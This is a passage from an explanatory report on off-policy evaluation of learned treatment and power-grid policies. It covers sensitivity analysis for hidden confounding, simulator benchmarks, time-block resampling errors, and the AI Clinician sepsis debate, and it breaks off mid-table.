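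### Putting a limit on the hidden factor

Sensitivity analysis replaces "there is no hidden confounding" with "hidden confounding is no stronger than this". The most popular version for reweighting methods is the marginal sensitivity model, which comes from Tan (2006), in *A Distributional Approach for Causal Inference Using Propensity Scores*. Write X for the recorded facts, T for the treatment (1 if given, 0 if not) and Y_t for the outcome a patient would have under treatment t. The model assumes that

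1/Λ ≤ [P(T=1|X, Y_t) / P(T=0|X, Y_t)] ÷ [P(T=1|X) / P(T=0|X)] ≤ Λ.

The first bracket is the odds of treatment given both the record and how the patient would fare. The second is the odds given the record alone. At Λ = 1, knowing how the patient would fare does not change the odds, so there is no hidden confounding. At Λ = 2, it can at most double or halve them. Λ cannot be estimated from the data, so someone has to choose it.

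Tan shows that the same limit applies to outcomes. The treated patients' probability of dying without the drug can differ from the death rate recorded for untreated patients by at most a factor of Λ. In the example the recorded rate is 13%, so at Λ = 2 between 6.5% and 26% of the treated patients would have died without the drug. Averaging this range with the 13% for the untreated half gives a death rate of 9.8% to 19.5% for "never treat".

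| Λ | Mortality under "never treat" | Better than the current 25% even at worst? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | Yes |
| 1.5 | 10.8% to 16.3% | Yes |
| 2 | 9.8% to 19.5% | Yes |
| 3 | 8.7% to 26.0% | No |

At Λ = 2.85, the true value for this hospital, the policy no longer saves lives in the worst case. A regulator who chose Λ = 2 would have wrongly concluded that it does.

Λ also depends on the version of the model. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) defines it by how much knowing the hidden factor changes the odds of treatment. Knowing that a patient is severely ill moves the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, so Λ is 9, and the range at that value is 7% to 52%. Paul Rosenbaum's older model compares the odds for two patients with the same record. They are 9:1 for a severe patient and 1:9 for a mild one, a ratio of 81. The same hospital's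 confounding strength is therefore 2.85, 9 or 81 depending on the scale, and a claim that a result is "robust up to 3" means little unless the developer states which scale it uses.

Tan applied the method to right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart to monitor it. The data covered 5,735 critically ill patients and 75 variables that a panel of specialists had chosen. After adjustment for these variables, 30-day survival was 64.0% with the procedure and 69.2% without. At Λ = 1.2 the procedure still looked harmful, with survival of at most 66.9% if everyone had it and at least 67.2% if nobody did. At Λ = 1.5, which is still fairly modest confounding, the two ranges overlapped, so doctors' tendency to use the procedure on sicker patients could have accounted for the whole difference, even after adjustment for the 75 variables.

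Tan calls judging which values are plausible "enormously difficult". One approach is to leave out each recorded variable in turn and see how much the odds of treatment change. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, did this with data on hormone therapy and found that, apart from strong predictors such as age, dropping a variable changed the odds by a factor of about 0.8 to 1.2. This is a sensible benchmark if the missing variable resembles the recorded ones, but a doctor's impression at the bedside may affect treatment more than any of them.

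Statisticians disagree about whether a sensitivity parameter needs a real-world meaning. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) describes two camps. One only wants to know how far a model's assumptions can be violated before the conclusion changes, while the other, which includes the economist James Heckman, wants parameters people can interpret. A regulator probably needs interpretable parameters, since it must decide whether a value of 2 represents a lot of confounding.

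### Bounds for a whole policy

Kallus and Zhou turned the marginal sensitivity model into a way of choosing policies. Let W̃ be a case's ordinary weight, one divided by the estimated probability of the treatment it received. The correct weight W then satisfies

1 + (W̃ − 1)/Λ ≤ W ≤ 1 + Λ(W̃ − 1).

For each candidate policy, their method searches these ranges for the weights that make the policy look worst relative to a baseline, such as the current standard of care. It then picks the policy with the best worst case. If the baseline is among the candidates, the method can always choose it when no other candidate has a better worst case.

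In the drug example W̃ is 2, so at Λ = 3 the weights can run from 1.33 to 4. The worst case gives 4 to every untreated patient who died and 1.33 to every survivor, for a mortality of 31%. The table above has 26% for the same Λ. The 31% is higher because its weights add up to only 840 patients instead of 1,000. Dorn and Guo show that leaving out constraints of this kind makes bounds too wide, sometimes by an arbitrarily large amount, and they give a method that converges on the narrowest valid range. A regulator should ask whether the bound it has been given is the narrowest valid one, because a bound that is too wide can lead it to reject a good policy.

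The model is also limited to reweighting recorded outcomes. If no untreated patient had died, estimated mortality under "never treat" would be zero at every Λ. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) warns that the model may be of little use when the missing outcomes are very unlike the recorded ones. For rejected loan applicants, the model has nothing to reweight because they have no repayment outcome.

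### One confounded decision or many

A small bias at each decision compounds over a sequence. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues illustrate this in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* with a treatment that has no effect and a hidden trait, present in half the patients, that determines who survives. They measure confounding by Γ, the largest ratio between the odds of treatment for two patients with the same record. At Γ = 2, doctors might treat 59% of patients with the trait and 41% of those without it.

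Among patients who received treatment at all T decisions, survivors outnumber deaths by Γ^(T/2) to 1. With Γ = 2, "always treat" appears to give 59% survival after one decision. After ten decisions, it appears to give 97% and "never treat" 3%. The true survival rate is 50% under both policies, and even an unlimited number of patients would not reduce the error.

Bounds on the effect of hidden confounding can be more informative if hidden factors affect only one decision and the analyst knows which. This is plausible where an experienced doctor makes the first choice on unrecorded grounds and staff then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. Namkoong and colleagues simulated sepsis care with up to five decisions, in which unrecorded illnesses influenced only whether patients got antibiotics on arrival. The true Γ was 5, and their bound showed early antibiotics to be better for any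 assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder bound on the same data showed this only up to 1.75. In a second simulation, of speech therapy for autistic children, ordinary OPE ranked the worse of two policies higher. The bound correctly showed that confounding at Γ = 2 could explain that policy's apparent advantage.

A Γ of 5 is milder than it may sound, since it means that doctors gave antibiotics to 69% of one group and 31% of the other. The drug example has a Γ of 81. The method would also need different mathematics to handle even two confounded decisions, and in the OVISS vasopressin study, control of the infection, which was not recorded, could have affected the choice in any hour.

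### The E-value

Medical papers often report a simpler measure. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe a hidden factor by two numbers. RR_EU is how many times more common the factor is among treated patients than untreated ones, and RR_UD is how many times it multiplies the risk of death. Together they can inflate a risk ratio by at most

B = (RR_EU × RR_UD) / (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1).

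The E-value is the size both numbers would need to have, if they were equal, to explain away an observed risk ratio RR completely:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the drug example, RR is 37/13, or 2.85, and the E-value is 5.1. Severe illness quadruples the risk of death and is nine times as common among the treated, so B is 3, which is enough to explain the whole RR. The result isn't safe just because 4 is less than 5.1, since only the larger of the two numbers, here 9, has to reach the E-value.

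OVISS reported an odds ratio for death of 0.81 when care matched the rule. For common outcomes, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of an odds ratio to approximate the risk ratio. That gives 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted, and the formula then yields an E-value of about 1.5. An unrecorded factor could therefore account for the association if it was 1.5 times as common in one group and changed the risk of death by the same ratio. Timely drainage of an abscess might well be such a factor.

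An E-value does not show whether such a factor exists. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends that researchers calculate the E-value for both the estimate and the confidence limit, name the confounders they have in mind, and compare the E-value with the associations of measured variables. The E-value also covers only factors outside the data, so it cannot detect confounding that enters through the reward, as *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) points out in a study of a stroke registry.

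### Instruments, proxies and negative controls

Other methods use extra variables to try to remove the bias, or at least detect it. Each replaces the assumption of no hidden confounding with a different assumption.

An instrumental variable shifts treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose a rota assigns patients to two doctors, one of whom gives the drug to 55% of patients and the other to 45%. If the drug does nothing, mortality is 25% under both doctors, and the false effect disappears. If the drug really added 24 points to mortality, mortality would be 2.4 points higher among the first doctor's patients. This method assumes that the doctors differ in no other way that affects mortality, which is doubtful if the one who prescribes the drug more often also gives fluids more aggressively. The estimate is also less precise. With 500 patients per doctor, the interval around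 the difference in mortality is plus or minus 5.4 points, too wide to distinguish 0 from 2.4. Finally, the result describes patients whose treatment depended on which doctor they saw, and a new policy may change treatment for different patients.

Proximal methods use proxies, which are imperfect signs of the hidden factor. Suppose a triage note indicates severity correctly 80% of the time. Adjusting for the note in the ordinary way moves the estimate for "never treat" only from 13% to 15%, because the note is wrong too often. With a second, equally imperfect sign whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, a proximal method can correct for the noise and, given enough data, arrive at 25%. For this to work, one proxy must have no direct effect on the outcome, the treatment must not affect the other proxy, and together the proxies must reflect every hidden factor that matters. *PAC Guarantees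 for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, under similar structural assumptions, proxies or instrument-like conditions can also give valid intervals for policy value over a sequence of decisions.

A negative control is a comparison where the true effect is known to be zero. For example, the drug cannot have affected how often patients were in hospital the year before they took it. If treated patients had many more earlier admissions than untreated patients whose records otherwise match, the groups differed before treatment, which is good evidence of confounding. Finding no difference is reassuring only if the hidden factor would have affected earlier admissions, and a sudden severe infection might not have.

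These checks cost little compared with a trial, and a developer who has a usable instrument or negative control should report it. But the checks rely on assumptions of their own, which the records cannot fully establish, just as they cannot fully establish that there is no hidden confounding.

### When the worst case is good enough

Defenders of OPE can reply that a regulator only needs to know whether the policy beats current practice, not its exact value. A range is enough to show this if even its worst end is better than current practice. Kallus and Zhou prove that if the true weights lie within the assumed ranges, the policy they select cannot do worse against the baseline than the calculated worst case, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as data accumulate.

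Kallus and Zhou tested their method on hormone therapy for menopause. Observational research had suggested that the therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%, but a large randomised trial in the Women's Health Initiative stopped its hormone arm early because heart disease had increased. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 from the trial. The outcome was blood pressure with an artificial bonus for treatment, so the results can be used to judge the method but not the therapy.

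When the bonus was moderate, policies that assumed no hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody. The cautious policies did better than treating nobody for some values of Λ. When the bonus was large enough for nearly everyone to benefit, the cautious policies withheld a treatment that worked, so they did worse than the policies that assumed no hidden confounding.

The reply is most convincing when the effect is very large. Sensitivity analysis grew out of the dispute over smoking and lung cancer, where the risk ratio is around 10 and the E-value about 19. No one has found a hidden factor of that strength. The reply is also stronger if the policy changes few decisions, or if the people or software making the original decisions had little information beyond what the record holds. An hourly vasopressin policy has none of these advantages. Its apparent effect on mortality is modest, it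 would start the drug far more often than clinicians did, and those clinicians could see things about the patient that the record doesn't hold.

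## Tests in simulators of patients and power grids

Checking an off-policy estimate requires knowing the policy's true value. Hospital records can't provide it because they lack the outcomes of treatments that patients did not get. According to *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026), this is why researchers test OPE methods on synthetic or partly synthetic data.

Researchers run a behaviour policy in a simulator, save the records and use them to estimate a target policy's value. Then they run the target policy in the same simulator and average the results. The difference between the estimate and this average is the estimator's error.

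Simulation is an easy test for an estimator because the simulated patients respond to treatment in the same way when the data are collected and when the new policy is run, and the behaviour policy usually uses only recorded information. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* describes its own comparison of this kind as evidence of best-case transfer. Passing this test doesn't show that an estimator would work in a hospital, though one that fails is unlikely to do better there.

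### How well the estimators do

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 estimators on eight simulated tasks, including small networks of positions, a car climbing a hill and an Atari racing game. Each trajectory had between two and 1,000 decisions. The researchers ran each target policy 10,000 times to get its true value.

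No estimator was consistently the most accurate. Voloshin and colleagues counted how often each one came within 10% of the most accurate. Among the methods they recommend, MAGIC, a hybrid that blends doubly robust estimates with FQE, did so most often, at 30% of the time. FQE alone did so 24% of the time, and the recommended form of importance sampling 5%. These figures only compare the estimators with each other, so an estimator can rank first on a task where all the estimates were poor.

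Every method was less accurate when trajectories were long or the two policies differed greatly. Which method was least affected depended partly on conditions an analyst may be unable to check. For example, the hybrids did much better than outcome models such as FQE when the researchers withheld part of the state, which is nearly always incomplete in hospital records.

In 2021, Fu and colleagues introduced another benchmark, DOPE. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that it scores estimators on both their accuracy and how well they choose policies. One of its measures, regret at k, is the difference in value between the best policy available and the best of the k policies that the estimator ranked highest. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, reports that DOPE found no method reliable across all tasks, and that estimates were better when the behaviour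 and target policies were similar. On AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze, only importance sampling consistently produced rankings that correlated positively with the true order.

Ranking policies is easier than estimating their values, because the estimates only have to be in the right order. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) tested rankings in a sepsis simulator. Each simulated patient has four vital signs and may have diabetes, and a policy can give any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. The reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death. Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies on 10,000 patients, ranked them using 10,000 more, and repeated this ten times.

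A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation. FQE averaged 0.89, weighted importance sampling 0.74, a learned model of how patients' states change 0.66, and a weighted doubly robust estimator 0.64. The learning algorithm's own estimates of its policies' performance scored below 0.3. A regulator should therefore give almost no weight to value estimates taken directly from training.

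For every estimator, the five highest-ranked policies included one about as good as the best of the 96, which supports using OPE to shortlist policies for a trial. The estimated values were less trustworthy. Weighted importance sampling gave scores across almost the whole range from −1 to 1, even for policies whose true value was above zero, and the patient model gave nearly every policy a score close to zero. The data were also unusually favourable because the behaviour policy picked treatments uniformly at random and so tried each one often.

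*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) is a harder test that resembles long-term care. It simulates eight invented diseases, each with 16 possible treatments and with symptoms that only partly reveal the patient's underlying condition. The records came from a simulated trial that re-randomised patients at each step. The trial had 131,072 patients for training and the same number for evaluation, whereas the largest real trial of this design had 2,876.

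The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for policies that copy the behaviour in the records and for policies trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL), the learning method that performed best. In the first of the eight diseases, the true average scores were about 24 for the copying policy and 79 for the CQL policy.

| Estimator | Error for the copying policy | Error for the CQL policy |
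|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.3 | 37.7 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 2.3 | 10.7 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 2.3 | 56.0 |
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 6.7 | 46.9 |
| Outcome model | 12.3 | 106.4 |

Most estimators were useless for the policy a developer would most want to submit, even with far more patients than any real trial of this kind. The estimates were reasonable only for the two kinds of policy that most often matched the recorded treatments. Hargrave and colleagues expect evaluation to be even harder with real clinical data. However, their outcome model was a simple regression, and they did not test FQE, which had done best in the sepsis simulator.

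For one of the diseases, they also varied the source of the training records. When the records came from simulated standard care instead of a randomised trial, only two of the seven learning methods produced a policy that beat standard care. One method's average score fell from 77 to −60. Ordinary clinical records are closer to the standard-care data, because clinicians try fewer alternatives than researchers do in a trial.

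*Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) uses a more varied set of candidate policies than DOPE and measures the risk of relying on an estimator's choices, as well as average accuracy. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) applies OPE to agents built on language models, using a learned model of the agent's environment. In one test, the true success rate fell from 15% to zero across five settings, while the estimate stayed at 54% to 55%. In another, the estimates fell along with the true rate but were three to six times too high. The environment model's error on held-out data had no consistent relation to the accuracy of its estimates, so a low error would not have shown that the estimates were reliable.

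*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a policy can become more effective without becoming safer, which a single policy value would not show. It also finds that performance depends on when the policy can intervene. Most studies of hospital records fix that timing artificially before learning starts.

### What happens when records are cut into blocks

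Nurses and doctors measure and treat patients at irregular times. Most learning software expects one state and one action per step, so researchers usually divide each stay into equal blocks of time and average what happened in each. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of policies learned from health data and found that 43 had resampled the data in this or a similar way. Only three of the 50 had tested a policy prospectively in people, and 45 relied entirely on retrospective evaluation.

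Suppose a nurse measures high blood glucose at 10:10 and raises the patient's insulin at 10:24, and glucose is back to normal by 11:30. An analyst who groups the data into four-hour blocks has to decide which glucose readings to pair with the insulin given between 8:00 and noon.

When an insulin dose is paired with readings from the same time block, some of those readings were taken after the dose. A policy trained this way learns to choose a dose using information that isn't available yet. *Off by a Beat* (Tang et al., 2026) examines this fault in sepsis records, where the average blood pressure for a block may already include the rise that a vasopressor caused.

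Testing on a separate group of patients does not expose the fault, because the analyst processed their records the same way. The policy gets the later readings during the test too, so OPE estimates how well it would do if it always had them. At the bedside those readings do not exist yet, and the policy must act on older ones.

The usual remedy is to pair each action with readings from the previous block. In the example, those are the glucose readings from 4:00 to 8:00, which were normal. The nurse then appears to have raised the insulin for no reason, and the high reading at 10:10 appears to result from the insulin.

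Frost and colleagues measured how often this reversal happens in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin drips. They found 39,342 cases where staff raised the insulin after a high reading and 2,049 where staff cut or stopped it after a low one. The median gaps were 14 and eight minutes, respectively. Grouping the records into time blocks reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of cases, and wider blocks reversed more. The short gaps explain why. If the first event happens at a random time and the second follows 14 minutes later, both fall in the same one-hour block 77% of the time and in the same four-hour block 94% of the time. Averaging also hid many dangerously high and low readings.

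### Harm that the estimate missed

To see how this affects patients, Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the FDA accepts in place of animal studies. They simulated ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children, and kept six of these 30 virtual patients for the final test. Each run ended after 48 hours, or earlier if glucose reached an extreme level.

A competent but imperfect software controller stood in for the clinician. It could change the insulin rate at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours, and it generated 10 million steps of data. Frost and colleagues then prepared four versions of the data: the original, one that treated every ten minutes as a new decision, and two with blocks of two and four hours. They trained three kinds of policy 50 times on each version and tested the resulting policies on the test patients with irregular decision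 times.

The two methods that try to improve on the data rather than copy it clearly beat the stand-in clinician when trained on the original records. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the stand-in clinician and scored up to 60% lower than those trained on the original records. Only policies trained on the original records consistently improved both the time patients spent in the healthy range and the share of runs that ended early.

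FQE did not detect the damage. For policies trained on blocks, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than they achieved. With the original records, its predictions were reasonably accurate.

The blocks are a more likely cause of the poor estimates than the reuse of training data. Frost and colleagues fitted FQE to the same records they had used to train the policies, which can inflate an estimate, but they did this for every version of the data, and the estimates for the original records were still good. Training on blocks favors actions that work well in a distorted version of events, and FQE then evaluates the policy using the same distorted version.

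The size of the effect in real hospitals is uncertain. The simulated controller had few measurements, and the timing of its decisions was unrelated to the patient's condition, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates. Frost and colleagues also tested only methods that learn without building a model of the patient.

Treating every ten minutes as a decision avoided most of the error in the estimate, but the resulting policies were still worse than those trained on the original records. They had been trained as if the dose could be corrected every ten minutes, which was not always possible. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the real intervals and giving the learning method the duration of each action. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* had already proposed this approach for value-based methods.

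Shorter blocks would also reduce the distortion, but they add decisions, which makes importance sampling less precise. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, measured this on 18,377 real intensive-care stays, keeping 15% (about 2,760) for testing. The table shows the more stable of their two sets of policies, scored by the estimated percentage of patients who survive. Clinicians scored 94.1.

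| Length of block | Estimated survival | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% | 93.5 to 97.9 | 48 |
| 2 hours | 95.2% | 92.6 to 97.1 | 81 |
| 4 hours | 94.9% | 92.5 to 96.7 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 94.1% | 92.0 to 95.7 | 306 |

All four intervals include the clinicians' score, so none of these results shows an improvement. The effective sample sizes are also inflated, because Sun and Tang capped the largest weights and blended each policy with 10% of the clinicians' behaviour.

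When Sun and Tang compared candidate policies, estimated survival approached 100% for those with the smallest effective sample sizes and fell as the effective sample size rose. The highest estimates were therefore among the least reliable. Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size to avoid selecting a policy based on such an estimate, but they chose that minimum by hand. A regulator could require developers to fix both the minimum and the block length before they see any results.

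FQE gave much narrower intervals on the same data. For the one-hour policy, its estimate was 94.4%, but its interval was 94.7% to 94.9%, which excludes the estimate. Such an interval is not convincing evidence that the policy beats the clinicians.

### Power-flow simulation and replay

Grid engineers can usually skip OPE and rely on their physical models. At each point i on the grid, the power entering or leaving has to satisfy

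P_i = Σ_j V_i V_j [G_ij cos(θ_i − θ_j) + B_ij sin(θ_i − θ_j)].

V is the size of the voltage at each point, and θ is its phase angle, which is how far its alternating cycle is ahead of or behind those at other points. G and B depend on the equipment connecting the points. A matching set of equations covers reactive power, which supports voltage without delivering energy. Software solves all the equations together to find the voltages and the flow on every line.

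In a simple example, three substations, A, B and C, are joined in a triangle by identical lines. A power station at A supplies 90 megawatts to a town at B. Ignoring losses, 60 megawatts take the direct line and 30 go through C, because that route is twice as long. If a controller disconnects the direct line, all 90 go through C. Lines rated at 80 megawatts would be overloaded, and an engineer can calculate this even if nobody has ever disconnected the direct line.

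In a replay test, an analyst runs a grid simulator on recorded demand, wind and sunshine, with the new controller making the decisions. The simulator recalculates the power flows for every few minutes of the record. Switch positions and battery charge carry over from one step to the next, so the effects of early decisions accumulate.

Replay has a large advantage over OPE because it does not need overlap between the old and new policies. However, it needs an accurate model of the grid and inputs that the new policy would not have changed.

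RTE, the French transmission operator, developed Grid2Op, an open-source simulator used in a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). A controller receives the state of a simulated grid every five minutes. It can switch lines on or off, rearrange connections inside substations or change the output of power stations. If a line stays overloaded for too long, the simulator disconnects it and its power moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. The run ends when the grid can no longer serve all its customers.

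Agents that used reinforcement learning won L2RPN contests in 2020, and one contest that year added an opponent that disconnected lines without warning. These results show that software can learn to keep a complicated simulated grid running, but they are weaker evidence about a real grid because the controllers trained in the same simulator that scored them. Many controllers could also use that simulator to preview an action before taking it. An error in the simulator would affect the training, the preview and the score in the same way, just as the four-hour blocks affected both the insulin policies and the estimates of their value.

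Voltage control suits replay fairly well. On a local network with many solar panels, a controller might adjust transformers and the panels' electronics to keep voltages within limits, and the equations give the resulting voltages directly. The interval between data points still matters. If clouds cut a solar farm's output from 5 megawatts to zero for 30 minutes of an hour, the hourly average is 2.5 megawatts. A controller could keep the voltage within limits at that average but not at 5 megawatts or at zero.

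Battery dispatch, deciding when to charge and discharge, also depends on forecasts. An analyst who gives the controller the recorded weather as its forecast is giving it information that wasn't available at decision time, much as same-block glucose readings do for an insulin policy. A fair replay uses the forecasts that were available at the time.

Recorded output can also understate how much wind power was available. When a grid operator orders a wind farm to cut production, the record shows only the reduced output. A replay that treats this figure as the available power will undervalue a controller that could have used the rest.

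### Where a simulated grid can be wrong

The failures that matter most are rare. If a controller has no blackouts in 1,000 independent simulated years, the upper 95% confidence limit on its blackout rate is about three per 1,000 years. But the years are not independent if they reuse the same ten years of weather. A once-in-50-years storm has an 82% chance of being absent from a ten-year record, and if it is absent, replaying the record a hundred times will not test the controller against that storm.

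Engineers can add failures deliberately, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 ways to lose one line, about 500,000 ways to lose two and about 166 million ways to lose three. The order and timing of the failures can also matter. Ordinary power-flow software calculates only the steady state the grid would reach after a change, so engineers cannot use it to check whether the grid would survive the seconds before that, when protective devices may disconnect more equipment.

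Simulating those seconds requires detailed models of generators and their controls, and these models have had important errors. In the western North American blackout of August 1996, growing oscillations split the grid into separate parts. When engineers simulated the event with the standard models of the time, the oscillations died away. In the South Australian blackout of September 2016, several wind farms reduced their output after a series of voltage dips because of a protection setting that the grid operator's models did not include. Training a controller on either set of models would not have penalized it for entering the conditions that led to the blackout.

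A developer can test for some of these errors by running the controller on many versions of the grid, with different line ratings, equipment delays and protection settings. As in sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding, the difficult part is choosing the ranges. Grid engineers have an advantage because they can measure how equipment responds to real disturbances and correct the model. But varying the settings already in the model would not have revealed the setting that was missing from the South Australian model.

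People's reactions are harder to model than equipment. Suppose a battery operator buys 100 megawatt-hours at €20 each and sells them at €100. Ignoring energy losses, a replay of old prices gives a profit of €8,000. If the operator's trades are large enough to raise the buying price to €30 and lower the selling price to €80, the profit is €5,000. Competitors may then change their bids, and control-room staff may override instructions they do not trust.

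OPE could be useful for this part of the problem. If a utility randomises which customers receive a high-price warning on a hot afternoon and logs the probabilities, importance sampling can estimate how much a different warning rule would have reduced demand. The weights stay manageable because there is only one decision per afternoon, and the data already include customers' reactions. A power-flow model can then calculate how that change in demand would affect the lines. The estimate is less reliable for a rule that warns far more people at once, because customers may react differently when their neighbours get warnings too.

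Records of control-room decisions are less promising for OPE. Operators follow written procedures, so they often take the same action in similar conditions, which leaves few alternatives to compare. They also act on phone calls from neighbouring control rooms and field crews. If the log omits those calls, they are hidden confounders, like doctors' unrecorded impressions.

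## Studies that score treatment policies on hospital records

Hospital records, unlike simulators, don't provide a policy's true value, so anyone checking an estimate has to look for indirect signs of error, such as an implausibly large benefit or a high score for an absurd policy. Both appear in the best-known study of this kind.

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors. The researchers developed it on records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital, using 80% to learn candidate policies and the rest to choose among them. They then tested the chosen policy on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other US intensive-care units.

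The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups, which served as the states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 actions. The score at the end was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The researchers built a model of the disease by counting how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, then calculated which policy would score highest in it. They ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to keep the policy from recommending treatments that doctors had rarely tried.

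They repeated this with 500 different clusterings and kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound under weighted importance sampling. In the test records, the median estimate was 84.5 for this policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. The policy would have given less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians did, with patients on a vasopressor 30% of the time instead of 17%.

Imperial BRC, a London research centre that supported the work, called the recommendations "more reliable than decisions made by human doctors" in its 2018 announcement, *Trust me, I'm an AI doctor*. It also said the system had learned from almost 100,000 patients, but the researchers used about 13,700 admissions to train the policy and most of the rest to test it.

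The size of the estimated benefit should have raised doubts. With survival scored as 100 and death as −100, a value of 84.5 means that at most 7.75% of patients die, whereas hospital mortality in the test records was 16.4%. The implied death rate is lower still because discounting shrinks the final score by 1% for every four-hour step. At 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, a policy that saved everybody would score about 87, so 84.5 implies that fewer than 2% die. (The same calculation gives the clinicians about 58, close to their estimated 56.9, so the scale is right.) If the estimate were correct, adjusting two treatments would have prevented at least half of all deaths, and perhaps nine in ten. Yet Komorowski and colleagues note that 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments had failed to reduce deaths from sepsis.

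The result also depended on how the researchers modelled the clinicians. When they kept the policy fixed and re-estimated clinicians' behaviour with 500 different clusterings, the policy's 95% lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4% of the clusterings. This is a demanding standard, but the same policy failed to meet it on the same records in about a third of the clusterings.

According to *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the AI Clinician paper did not report an effective sample size. The best indication comes from the sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues, which shared three authors with the AI Clinician paper and used the same Boston database, 750 clusters and a similar grid of 25 actions. On average, only 25 of that study's 3,855 test patients received treatment that matched the learned policy throughout.

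The AI Clinician team avoided weights of zero by assuming that the policy would take its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions 1% of the time. A single departure from the recommended treatment then makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would. A count of non-zero weights would therefore include every patient, even if only a few determined the estimate.

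### The dispute over giving no drugs

The AI Clinician paper also included scores for a random policy and a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the policy of giving neither outscored the clinicians in most of the 500 models. They attributed this to importance sampling, in which the deaths of very ill patients count little against a policy that would have treated them differently.

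In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-drug score was not comparable with the others because it came only from the healthiest patients. They argued that their own policy had not benefited in the same way, because it would then mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave.

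This defence rests on a confusion between learning and scoring. The disease model determined what each policy recommended. Importance sampling was used only afterwards, to score the 500 candidates and choose one, so the scores could be biased without the bias showing in the recommendations. Jeter and colleagues make a similar mistake when they suggest that the software learned to avoid treating very sick patients because their deaths carried a penalty. But their observation about the no-drug policy still holds, and it makes the learned policy's high score weak evidence.

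The reply offered two further pieces of evidence. The first was that clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. Even at 5%, only one patient in 400 would match the policy for two decisions in a row, and one in 8,000 for three.

The second was a simulation in which Komorowski and colleagues ran their disease model with the clinicians' own policy to produce 2.5 million virtual stays. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This shows that the model can reproduce the outcomes of the care it was built from, but not that it can predict the outcomes of care that clinicians rarely gave.

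Jeter and colleagues had also rebuilt the system, using one-hour blocks and 5,366 Boston patients who had all received both treatments. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period while their version of the policy recommended nothing. The reply fairly objects that this was a different model trained on a different group, and that one patient proves little. It adds that the patient's real doctors had also tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours, and that "external factors" probably explained why. If so, the doctors acted on something the record does not contain, and the assumption of no unmeasured confounding fails for that patient. Nobody knows how many other patients it fails for.

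The two sides disagreed less about regulation than the tone of their exchange suggests. The reply described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device and called for prospective testing. Its authors had also contributed to guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare that Gottesman and others published in January 2019.

### Random treatment that outscores doctors

More than one study has found the no-drug result. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis records from the same Boston database. They compared four reinforcement learning methods, a model that imitates clinicians, and five naive, clinically indefensible policies. They also varied the estimator and the reward.

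The table shows some of their results for a reward based on NEWS2, a score that hospitals use to spot deterioration from vital signs. Values closer to zero are better. The last column gives an F1 score for agreement with the clinicians' choices, where 1 is perfect.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive policy labelled "weight" | −3.78 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
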